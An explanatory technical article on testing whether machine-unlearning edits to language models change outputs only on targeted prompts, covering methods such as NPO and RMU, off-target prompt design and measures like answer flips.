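# Selectivity tests for unlearning: checking whether an edited model changes only on targeted prompts

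## What a selectivity test asks

Machine unlearning means editing a trained AI model so that it stops showing particular knowledge. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, want this for several reasons. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to the erasure of their personal data, copyright holders object to models that reproduce their books, and some knowledge, such as how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, could help an attacker. The clean remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without the offending texts, but that costs far too much for a large model, so developers alter the weights (the learned numbers) of the existing model.

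A selectivity test checks whether an unlearning edit changed the model only where the developers intended. The tester gives the same prompts to the model from immediately before the edit (the baseline model) and to the edited model (the unlearned model), then compares their answers. The knowledge marked for removal is the target, and a prompt is on-target if its answer draws on that knowledge. The test is mainly about off-target prompts, whose answers should not depend on the target.

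In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One on-target prompt was "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" (the answer is 73). The baseline model revealed 23 of 25 facts when asked direct questions like this one. It revealed 4 after an edit with a method called NPO, and 1 after an edit with a method called RMU. An off-target prompt tested spelling, which the edits were not meant to affect: "In the word Challenger, what is the first letter to make a second appearance?" The baseline correctly answered L, but the NPO-edited model answered C, and the RMU-edited model repeated the word "Answer" over and over.

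### How three common methods work

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. Training removes the content of the forget set from the model and uses the retain set to preserve the rest of what the model has learned.

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text a higher probability *p*, which lowers the loss, −log *p*. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the updates do not shrink once the model has forgotten an example, so each further step can change the output by about the same amount. In their runs with a language model, general performance dropped quickly to zero and the answers turned into gibberish,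 which they call catastrophic collapse.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a proposed repair to gradient ascent. For each forget-set answer, let *r* be the probability that the edited model gives it, divided by the probability that the baseline gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). This weight is 1 at the start, where *r* = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls, so training has little further effect on answers the model has already forgotten.

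Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. On forget-set text, it trains a layer's activations towards a random direction, which leaves later layers little usable information. On retain-set text, it penalises any departure from the baseline's activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, introduced the method. Its first version, called CUT, used the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, rather than a random direction.

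### Why the change spreads

All of these methods compute the loss from strings of text, or from the activations those strings produce, with no term for the fact itself. Any change to the weights that improves the loss therefore meets the training objective.

Training can make "Paris" less likely in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" by damaging the link between France and Paris, which is what the developer wants. It can also damage the model's handling of the word "capital", which affects every other capital, or its tendency to follow "is" with a noun, which affects much of English. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), a progress report by Filip Sondej and co-authors, describes these three kinds of damage. When they unlearned France's capital, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect seemed somewhat stronger for countries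 near France, with exceptions. Only correct statements became less likely ("The capital of Italy is Paris" did not), and the effect transferred very weakly to languages with other alphabets. They guess that the edit mostly disrupted how the model processes the English word "capital" in this context. This is an informal observation on a single fact, so the 75% figure may not hold for other edits.

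*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides some support for the part about languages. It reports scores on retained questions in several languages after unlearning in one of them. Scores could fall on questions in the language used for unlearning, while changes in the other languages were generally small and formed no consistent pattern.

Direct evidence also shows that unlearning damages sentence patterns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) separates the tokens of each forget-set answer into the template ("The full name of the author is") and the keywords that carry the information, and tracks the loss on both. As unlearning went on, it suppressed the template more than the keywords. Peleg and colleagues tested for the same kind of damage with questions that copy the form of the forget-set questions but concern something else, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did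 Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" The baseline answered 36% of these correctly. Accuracy fell to 6% after gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set), 26% after NPO and 34% after RMU.

One way to limit the damage to retained knowledge is to avoid unlearning ordinary words. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, point out that the usual loss covers every token of a forget-set document, including words like "that" and "she". They trained one helper model on all the data and another on only the retained data, then unlearned only the tokens on which the two disagreed by more than a threshold, along with their immediate neighbours. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with this method and to 0.17 with plain gradient difference. Unlearning common words therefore accounts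 for only a small part of the damage on that benchmark.

That leaves only the retain set to protect the model's other knowledge, and it protects well only what it covers. Peleg and colleagues attribute the spelling failure in the Challenger experiment above to the word "Challenger" appearing only in the forget set. The RMU-edited model broke down on every capitalised "Challenger" but never on the lowercase word. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as their retain set. Their edited model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target.

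Adding text close to the target to the retain set sometimes helps preserve other knowledge. When the retain set included other facts about the shuttle and questions built on the word itself, the model answered 45.2% of the retained questions correctly after unlearning with gradient difference, instead of 23.8%. The baseline was 51.1%. With RMU and its relatives, such text can interfere with the unlearning. Li and colleagues collected subject-specific retain sets but put them aside because such texts tend to reteach the model what it has just unlearned. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that a variant of RMU hardly unlearned anything with those sets. The texts to forget and to retain overlapped in their single words by an average of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for computer security.

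A developer therefore cannot tell from the training recipe how far an edit's effects extend. Someone has to test the edited model, and must first decide what the test is meant to establish.

### Four claims that pass for one

Someone who reports that an edit "changed nothing else" may mean any of the following:

1. Off target, the two models' outputs are identical.
2. Off target, their outputs differ by less than a margin stated in advance.
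3. Off target, the quality of the outputs has not fallen.
4. The outputs change less off target than on target.

Identity is the easiest of these to refute and the hardest to establish, because one off-target prompt with a different output disproves it and no number of matching prompts proves it. For example, a tester who wrote "challenger" only in lowercase would have found the RMU edit harmless to that word. If the outputs being compared are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, identity is almost certainly false for any edit to weights that all prompts pass through. The written answer can still stay the same, since a small shift in probabilities often leaves the same token most likely. Only the way a system is built could prove identity, for example if a filter sends on-target prompts elsewhere and the original model answers the others.

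A test can support the claim that an edit changes a model's outputs on untargeted prompts by less than a set margin. The tester must first decide which population of prompts the claim covers, how to measure the difference between two outputs, and how large a difference counts as negligible (the equivalence margin). The tester then needs enough prompts to show that the difference plus its sampling error is below the margin. Failing to detect a difference is not enough, because a test with very few prompts will miss almost any difference.

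To compare the quality of the two models' answers, the tester needs correct answers to check them against or a judge to rate them. The usual evidence is accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it this way. A single broad score can miss substantial damage. After Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in succession with NPO, MMLU accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.0% for the baseline. But on their own questions about facts the model should have kept, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 43.3%. A language model acting as judge also scored the edited model's answers to everyday requests at 37.5, below the 50 that would mean parity with the baseline.

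The requirement that quality "has not fallen" also needs a margin, because a finite sample can only show that quality has not fallen by more than a certain amount. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) set such limits before comparing methods. They discarded any run in which the loss on the retain set rose by more than 0.05. In the experiments on hazardous biology, they also discarded any run in which MMLU accuracy, excluding questions on biology and health, dropped by more than one percentage point. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.05 means that the typical token of retained text becomes about 5% less probable. They chose 0.05 to allow for random fluctuation in the loss, not to reflect how much change a user would tolerate.

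A limit on how many answers change is stricter than an equal limit on lost accuracy. If at most 2% of prompts get a different answer, accuracy across all the prompts can fall by at most two percentage points. But accuracy can stay flat while many answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

The comparative claim, that off-target outputs changed less than on-target ones, is the weakest and probably the one most often true. Testing it requires on-target prompts and the same measure of change for both groups. The France edit satisfies it, since Italy's capital was affected 75% as much as the target. NPO on the Challenger facts satisfies it by a wider margin. Known target facts fell by 76 percentage points, while accuracy on more distant subjects, such as other accidents and other space missions, fell by 9.6 points. But baseline accuracy on those distant questions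 was only 47.6%, so it fell by about a fifth. The two drops are also not quite comparable, because Peleg and colleagues count a target fact as known if the model answers any one of its rewordings correctly, but average accuracy over the retained questions.

### Compared with what?

All four claims compare the unlearned model with its baseline. The research literature on unlearning often has a different comparison in mind. Zhang and colleagues define the ideal outcome as the retrained model, one trained on the retain set only, as if the forget set had never existed. (For them the retain set is everything in the training data apart from the forget set. In practice it is usually a much smaller sample.)

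The baseline shows what the edit changed, while the retrained model shows what should have changed, which includes some behavior outside the target. Texts about the Challenger disaster also teach a model something about rockets, the 1980s and English sentences, so a model that never saw them would differ slightly in all of these. Chance in training adds to the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on a small artificial classification task, where retraining takes little compute. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Before any unlearning, the divergence between the original and retrained classifiers was 1.70 on the forget data and 0.02 on the retain data. Because the second figure is not zero, an edit that left every off-target output unchanged would, by this standard, have changed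 slightly too little.

For most real models, retraining without the target data to produce a reference is too expensive. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using invented material. TOFU, for example, consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, unlearn some, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. Peleg and colleagues object that these newly added facts are not entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge the way real facts are. For hazardous knowledge, it is hard even to say what retraining would leave out, because the target is a whole field and the developer has only samples of it.

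So a selectivity test normally compares the edited model with the baseline, and how well this works depends on the prompt. The retrained model and the baseline should give nearly the same answer to a question about baking bread, so if the edited model's answer is clearly different, the edit has most likely done damage. But the retrained model might well differ from the baseline on a question about the shuttle's earlier flights, which makes a difference in the edited model's answer harder to interpret.

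The edited model should also be compared with the model as it was before any unlearning. In a TOFU experiment, that is the model after fine-tuning on the invented authors. Using the original model as the baseline would mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of unlearning. If a developer removes four topics in succession, comparing the final model with the one just before the fourth edit hides any damage from the first three.

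### Usefulness and completeness are separate questions

Unlearning can make a model more useful in some respect and still change it a great deal. Peleg and colleagues tested the NPO-edited model on new wordings of retained questions from its training. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% because the edit had taught the model the retain set. A developer who cares only whether the product still works may accept this, but it is a large off-target change, and the same model got worse on questions from outside the training set.

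Off-target tests don't measure how completely an edit removed the target, so an edit that does nothing passes all of them. RMU's edit of the Challenger facts is closer to doing nothing than its result on direct questions suggests. When Peleg and colleagues reversed the questions, asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, all 25 facts could still be recovered from the RMU-edited model. Its accuracy on general knowledge had fallen only from 86% to 84%. Gradient difference removed far more, leaving only 4 of the 25 facts recoverable by any form of question, but it lowered general knowledge accuracy to 64%.

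## Choosing the off-target prompts

The choice of off-target prompts can determine the result of a selectivity test. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give an example from knowledge editing, a neighbouring field in which researchers change single facts in a model instead of removing them. In one of the methods they tried, they used ordinary fine-tuning to train a single layer of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on the new fact. The model's accuracy on randomly drawn unrelated facts fell from 24.2% to 23.2%. On facts about similar subjects, the share of prompts for which it gave a higher probability to the true answer than to the newly inserted one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two scores measure different things and come from different sets of edits, but a tester who used only the random facts would have reported almost no side effects.

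To choose off-target prompts, the tester first writes down what the target includes and excludes, then writes prompts that are progressively less related to it. The tester removes any prompts that overlap with the target, varies the format of the rest, and finalizes the set before looking at any output of the unlearned model.

### How earlier tests chose their prompts

The random facts in that example came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset that researchers had adapted to test edits. Each record holds a fact to edit, a rewording of it and one unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues tried seven editing methods, and accuracy on the unrelated facts stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for all of them. They concluded that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because the unrelated facts are sampled from a huge space, while damage is most likely to affect facts about neighbouring subjects.

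The CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records and about 82,000 neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects that share the true answer an edit overwrites. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the neighbourhood prompts ask about other physicists. After that edit, models edited with two of the methods also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. Neighbourhood prompts are good at catching this kind of error, but they don't test whether the edit changed other facts about the same subject, such as where Curie was born.

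In January 2024, unlearning got its own set of off-target prompts graded by distance from the target, in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes TOFU as having 4,000 questions, 20 on each author, of which users unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%. The off-target questions start with the remaining invented authors, then move to real authors (100 questions) and general facts about the world (117 questions). The usual summary score is a harmonic mean over all three sets, so it does not show which set's score fell.

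*Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, notes that tests of hazardous-knowledge unlearning that use WMDP take their off-target questions from MMLU. The average MMLU score combines subjects close to the target, such as virology, with many unrelated ones. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) later tested eight unlearned models that had shown only minimal losses in earlier MMLU results. They sorted questions by distance from the target and found that all eight models had lost accuracy, even on distant subjects.

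### Writing down the boundary

Testers can identify off-target prompts only after writing down what the target includes. If the target is a set of facts, they can list the facts. Peleg and colleagues, for example, used one language model to draft 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, then checked them with another model and by hand. A prompt is on-target if answering it correctly requires at least one of those facts.

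The list of target prompts has to cover more than the original wording. Wang and colleagues use the fact that Prince William is Prince Charles's son. They count four kinds of question as part of the same target: rewordings, questions that give Charles another name, the reverse question ("Who is William's father?"), and questions that need the fact as a step, such as "When is Charles's son's birthday?" A model that has lost the link between the two men should fail this last question. It should still answer correctly when the question names William, so "When is William's birthday?" is a good off-target prompt very close to the target's boundary.

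Searching for the target's name will miss some on-target prompts. For example, Peleg and colleagues ask how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The question depends on a target fact but never mentions Challenger.

When the target is a whole field, such as dangerous virology, nobody can list every fact in it. The tester has to define the target with a rule or a list of topics instead, and some prompts, such as one asking how a smallpox vaccine works, will remain arguably on or off target. The tester should put these on a separate list, publish their results, and not count them for or against the claim that the edit is selective.

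### Rings of distance

The off-target prompts can then go into rings around the target. Peleg and colleagues use 16 tiers of decreasing closeness, together with general-knowledge questions and two sets that match the target in wording or form but not in subject. Fewer rings will do for most tests. For the Challenger disaster they might look like this:

| Prompts | Example | What a change would suggest |
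|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other facts | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight | The edit removed the shuttle as well as the accident |
| Sister subjects | The shuttle Columbia and its loss | The edit affects similar events |
| Wider field | Other accidents, other space missions | Damage across the field |
| Generic | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | Damage to the model as a whole |
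| Same words, other subject | The depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench | The edit reacts to a word |
| Same form, other subject | Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, in seconds | The edit damaged a type of question |

People can judge the distances themselves for small sets of prompts, but Rinberg and colleagues automated this for larger sets. A language model first names the topic of each biology question in WMDP, which gives 584 topics. For each topic, a search program returns the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). The language model then extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them. This produces 352,961 different questions, each with a distance from the target.

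The ten articles nearest to the influenza B virus are about other flu viruses. Rhinovirus and other respiratory viruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between ranks 250 and 500. Lists of films and database software appear beyond rank 500.

But rank is only a rough guide. Wikipedia has so much on influenza that the 400th-nearest article may still be closely related, whereas for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be off the subject. Words with several meanings can also distort the ranking. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide, is an album of the same name, and the colour orange follows a few places later. Rinberg and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and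 the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. These results support grouping topics into a few wide rings, but not ranking distant topics against each other.

### How far the damage reaches

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage falls with distance for many targets. They split Wikipedia articles into passages and used embeddings to group similar passages into ten topic clusters. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages each from each cluster, then unlearned each of the 100 sets, starting from the same model every time.

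They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the algorithms gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier output with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

Their measure is the perplexity ratio, which is the unlearned model's perplexity on a text divided by the baseline's. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. At a ratio of 2, the unlearned model gives each token, on geometric average, half the probability that the baseline does.

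Su and colleagues computed the ratio for the forget set, for other passages from the same cluster, and for passages from the other nine clusters. For Llama under gradient ascent, the averages were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42. The last figure means that the model gave a typical token in a passage on a different topic only about 41% of its former probability. The averages followed the same order for every combination of model and algorithm. Under gradient ascent, some individual passages had ratios far above the average.

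Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while the other two algorithms, NPO and UNDIAL, multiplied perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 across both models. NPO and UNDIAL affected other topics even less, but this is weak evidence of selectivity because they had little effect on the target either. Su and colleagues account for this elsewhere with a collateral damage ratio, which divides off-target damage by on-target damage.

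Even with the same algorithm and settings, unlearning some topics caused wider damage than unlearning others, and some topics were easier to damage. Su and colleagues report a ratio of 2.15 between the largest and smallest effects across the 100 forget sets for Llama under gradient ascent. This figure may be a mistake, because they give the same number for the ratio between the forget set and other topics, where it is correct (5.20 / 2.42). Their comparison of topics still shows clear variation, so a good result for one edit is limited evidence about the next, even when the algorithm and settings are the same.

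Perplexity can rise without a model losing any knowledge. To check for lost knowledge, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell most on the forget sets, from 61.4% to 52.1% (9.3 points). It fell from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic (3.6 points) and from 59.0% to 56.2% on other topics (2.9 points). The 0.7-point difference between these last two drops is only weak evidence that gradient ascent affects the same topic more than other topics.

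The experiment has other limits. Su and colleagues ran the multiple-choice check on only one combination of model and algorithm, kept the training settings fixed, and did not test methods such as RMU that work on activations. Plain gradient ascent has no retain set, so 2.42 is probably closer to a bad case than a typical one. All the passages come from Wikipedia, so some of the damage on other topics may be to the model's handling of encyclopedia prose, although the multiple-choice results suggest that it lost some knowledge too.

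Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the curves differed by method. Accuracy dropped most near the target and, for most methods, recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to behave like one that knows nothing of the subject, but stayed well below the baseline at every distance with gradient difference. ELM's curve looked almost the same on four models, so the shape may depend more on the method than on the model.

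Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that damage was also concentrated near the forget set in image classifiers. Their networks were small enough to retrain, so they compared each edited network with a retrained one. In one experiment, they deleted half the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes. The retrained network recognised 49.6% of couches in new pictures, and the network edited with gradient ascent recognised 31.0%. Over all classes, the figures were 72.1% and 69.6%. Since couches are one class in 100, the 18.6-point loss lowers the overall score by less than 0.2 points.

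They also worked out why this happens in a simple case, linear regression with one deleted example. Gradient ascent moves the weights along the deleted example's feature vector, *x*_f. The prediction for another example, with feature vector *x*_q, therefore changes in proportion to the overlap ⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩. The expected increase in squared error over retraining is proportional to the square of this overlap, apart from terms that vanish as the dataset grows. An example with half the overlap therefore has about a quarter of the extra error, and one with no overlap has almost none.

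Language models are far from linear, and Dolgova and Stich tested only image classifiers, mostly with forget sets of similar pictures. Still, the result is a reason to expect the most damage close to the target. It may also help explain why damage to language models extends so far from the target, since any two English texts share words and grammar and so probably overlap somewhat.

### Why generic prompts are the easiest test to pass

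Unlearning usually does the least damage to answers to generic prompts, such as a request for a bread recipe. Retain sets often consist of general text, so training already helps preserve these answers. The model also tends to assign them high probability, so small shifts rarely change them. Finally, generic prompts rarely share names or sentence forms with the target.

Peleg and colleagues' results for the Challenger edits show how much this matters. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the most distant questions first. These edits used the narrower retain set, which had no other facts about the shuttle itself.

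| Questions | Baseline | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| More distant subjects (tiers 6–15) | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Close subjects (tiers 1–5) | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |

The NPO-edited model lost more than half of what the baseline knew about the rest of the shuttle's history, and the RMU-edited model answered none of those questions correctly. Yet both methods appear to do little damage to general knowledge. On a test with 30 general-knowledge questions, a drop of one percentage point is about a third of a question, so the test would most likely show no change.

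Generic prompts still belong in the test. Gradient difference lowered the model's general knowledge score by 22 points, and damage on that scale should worry a developer more than damage close to the target. Failing on generic prompts is therefore strong evidence against an edit, but passing is only weak evidence that the edit was selective.

The RMU column also shows that the edit's effects depend on more than distance in meaning. The RMU-edited model could still answer questions about close subjects but not about the shuttle's own history, probably because it breaks down on the capitalised name, which questions about the shuttle usually contain.

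### Off-target prompts that contain target words

A tester can look for this kind of damage with questions that use the target's words in another sense. Peleg and colleagues use a set of such questions, including one about the depth of the Challenger Deep. The baseline answered 70% correctly. Accuracy fell to 42% after gradient difference, 58% after NPO and 56% after RMU. On general knowledge, NPO and RMU lowered accuracy by only one and two points, respectively.

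Another approach is to mention the target and then ask about something else. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this called CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt from CounterFact. Suppose an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The original prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The new prompt first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then continues with the same words about Montesquieu, and the right answer is still French.

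The extra sentence had a large effect. The figures below give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that write a new fact directly into chosen layers.

| Model | Original prompt | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
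| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Without this baseline, a tester would blame the edits for the whole drop. Subtracting those 20 points leaves drops of 26 points for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for fine-tuning. MEMIT did best on the original prompts, but fine-tuning did best once the prompts mentioned the edit.

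For unlearning, *Position* makes an even smaller change to the prompt. It replaces one wrong answer option in ordinary MMLU questions with a phrase connected to the hazardous target, leaving the question and the correct option the same. On these modified questions, a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU scored close to random guessing. Its accuracy dropped less in college chemistry and virology, but in virology it already scored below chance on the unmodified questions.

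*BLUR* (2025) suggests that this weakness varies a lot between methods. It reports tests with target text inserted into MMLU questions, in which the methods other than RMU held up fairly well. This fits how RMU works, because it scrambles the model's activations on target text, and the model uses those activations when it processes later words in the prompt.

But methods that withstand an inserted phrase can still have trouble with mixed requests. *BLUR* also joins a question about the target and a question about retained knowledge into a single prompt. On TOFU, gradient ascent with a penalty for moving away from the baseline on retained text had an overlap score between retained answers and reference answers of 0.59 for separate questions and 0.38 for joined ones.

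A mixed prompt asks one question about the target and another about something else. The edit is supposed to change the answer to the first question, so only the answer to the second can count as off-target. Multiple-choice questions in which a wrong option has been swapped for one about the target don't have this problem, because picking the right answer requires no knowledge of the target.

Some developers may accept a model that breaks down whenever a prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen. That is reasonable for a safety measure, but they should then count all such prompts as targets and say so before the test. If they claim that the edit affects only questions *about* the pathogen, the edited model must also pass the test on prompts that only mention it.

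### Removing overlaps

An off-target set that includes on-target prompts makes a successful edit look damaging. Overlap with the edit's own retain set can have the opposite effect and make a damaging edit look harmless, because the model was trained on those same prompts during the edit.

Automatic methods for choosing off-target prompts tend to include some on-target ones. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest article in Rinberg and colleagues' search is about turning anthrax into a weapon, which is surely part of what a biosecurity edit should remove. They wanted to plot the whole curve of damage, so this was not a problem for their study. However, a tester who wants to call a ring off-target has to check the nearest prompts by hand against the written boundary.

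When the target covers many topics, a prompt may be close to one topic and far from another. Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. For a selectivity test, it makes more sense to count it only at the shortest distance, because otherwise damage to near prompts will show up in the distant rings and make the edit's reach look greater than it is.

To avoid overlap with the retain set, the tester needs the set itself or at least a description of it. Removing exact copies is not enough, since a reworded question still tests an answer the model was trained on. Peleg and colleagues use separate questions for training and testing. They also exclude tiers 11 to 15 from training to measure how well the protection extends to subjects not covered in training.

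### Varying the format

An edit can damage one kind of output and leave another unchanged, so each ring should contain several formats. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they only require the model to choose among given answers. MMLU scores, for example, did not reflect the worse everyday answers after the four NPO edits.

Multiple-choice sets can also distort a comparison if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the options. In Rinberg and colleagues' questions, the correct answer is C 44.1% of the time and D only 8.1%. They point out that the comparison is fair because both models get the same questions. That holds as long as the edited model still chooses answers by their content. If the edit made it choose C every time, it would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the damage would look smaller than it was. Shuffling the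 options removes this problem.

Direct questions require the model to produce the answer itself. Completions, where the model continues a sentence, show whether it retains the knowledge outside the question-and-answer format that many forget sets use. Long answers are a harder test because each token depends on those before it, so one changed word near the start can change the rest of the answer. For this reason, Peleg and colleagues give the first token of each answer half the weight in their unlearning method.

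Conversations are useful test prompts because users often change the subject. A tester can open with a question about the target and then ask for a bread recipe. This is the form the CounterFact+ test would take in ordinary use, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test dialogue and leave it for future work.

Writing the same question in several formats helps the tester separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. If the model fails on the year of the shuttle's first flight only in multiple-choice form, the format is the likely problem. Using different questions in each format would mix the two effects.

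### Fixing the set before looking

The tester should choose the prompts, and assign each one to a ring, before seeing any output from the unlearned model. A tester who has seen the outputs can easily reclassify a prompt as on-target because its answer changed, or add more prompts like one that failed. Giving the finished list to someone outside the team, or publishing it, lets others check that the list came before the outputs.

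The tester may use the baseline model at this stage, for example to find out which questions it can answer. A question that the baseline gets wrong cannot show a loss of accuracy, and in the Challenger test the baseline got more than half of the questions wrong in most rings. But if the tester keeps only the questions it gets right, the score can only go down, which creates another bias. It is safer to keep some of both and report changes in each direction.

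A trial edit can help a tester decide how wide the near rings should be. Dolgova and Stich used one to tune their unlearning method. They took a single gradient ascent step on a copy of the original network, sorted the retained pictures by similarity to the forget set, and checked which groups lost accuracy. A tester could do the same with prompts, without touching the model under test.

Embeddings take less compute to use as a guide, but they are less reliable. Su and colleagues tried to predict damage to Llama using only the relation between the average embedding of the forget set and that of the test passages. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Some prompts that look distant will therefore be more exposed to damage than their place in the rings suggests.

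The tester should then report the results for each ring separately. An average over all the prompts depends on how many the tester wrote for each ring, so adding a few hundred generic questions would improve the average without any change to the model.

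## Measuring how far two models' answers differ

Once the prompts are fixed, the tester runs both models on them and measures how far their answers differ. Different measures can give very different results for the same edit. Suppose each model answers 200 off-target questions, and the edit turns 12 answers from right to wrong and another 12 from wrong to right. The two models have the same accuracy, but 24 of the 200 answers, or 12%, have changed between right and wrong.

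Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) separate capability measures from distance measures in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. A capability measure, such as accuracy or perplexity, scores each model on its own, and the tester then compares the two scores. A distance measure compares the two models' outputs directly, prompt by prompt. A tester needs a capability measure to claim that quality has not fallen and a distance measure to claim that little has changed.

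### Accuracy and flips

Dutta and colleagues studied compressed models, mostly quantized ones, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. A compressed model should behave like the original on all prompts, just as an unlearned model should on untargeted prompts. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. But up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, and only one scheme caused almost no flips.

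Gains and losses balance even though the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and each question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama-2-70B-chat was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers are easier to change. After 4-bit quantization, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones, and a fair share of the changed wrong answers became correct. Unlearning can also produce gains through the retain set, as it did in the Challenger experiment.

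Dutta and colleagues count only answers that change between right and wrong. They leave out wrong answers that become different wrong answers, partly because free-form answers rarely match exactly. On MMLU, including them would have raised the count by 43%. A selectivity test should include them for multiple-choice questions, because it tests the claim that the model changes only on targeted prompts. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that picks one of several named options and tested it on 800 benchmark questions. Rounding its weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy by half a percentage point but changed 171 choices, of which 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong option to another.

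The tester should report gains and losses separately. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give the arithmetic. If *V* of *N* answers flip between right and wrong, and a fraction *f* of those flips are gains, then

new accuracy = old accuracy + *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*.

In the example with 200 questions, *V* is 24 and *f* is 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change. If only 6 of the 24 flips were gains, accuracy would fall by six percentage points.

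The same model can pass a test that limits changes in accuracy and fail one that limits flips. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested shortcuts for running language models faster. Two set-ups that used 8-bit numbers passed a test that allowed accuracy to change by up to one percentage point. Both failed a test that allowed up to 0.5 percentage points more flips than reruns of the unmodified set-up produced.

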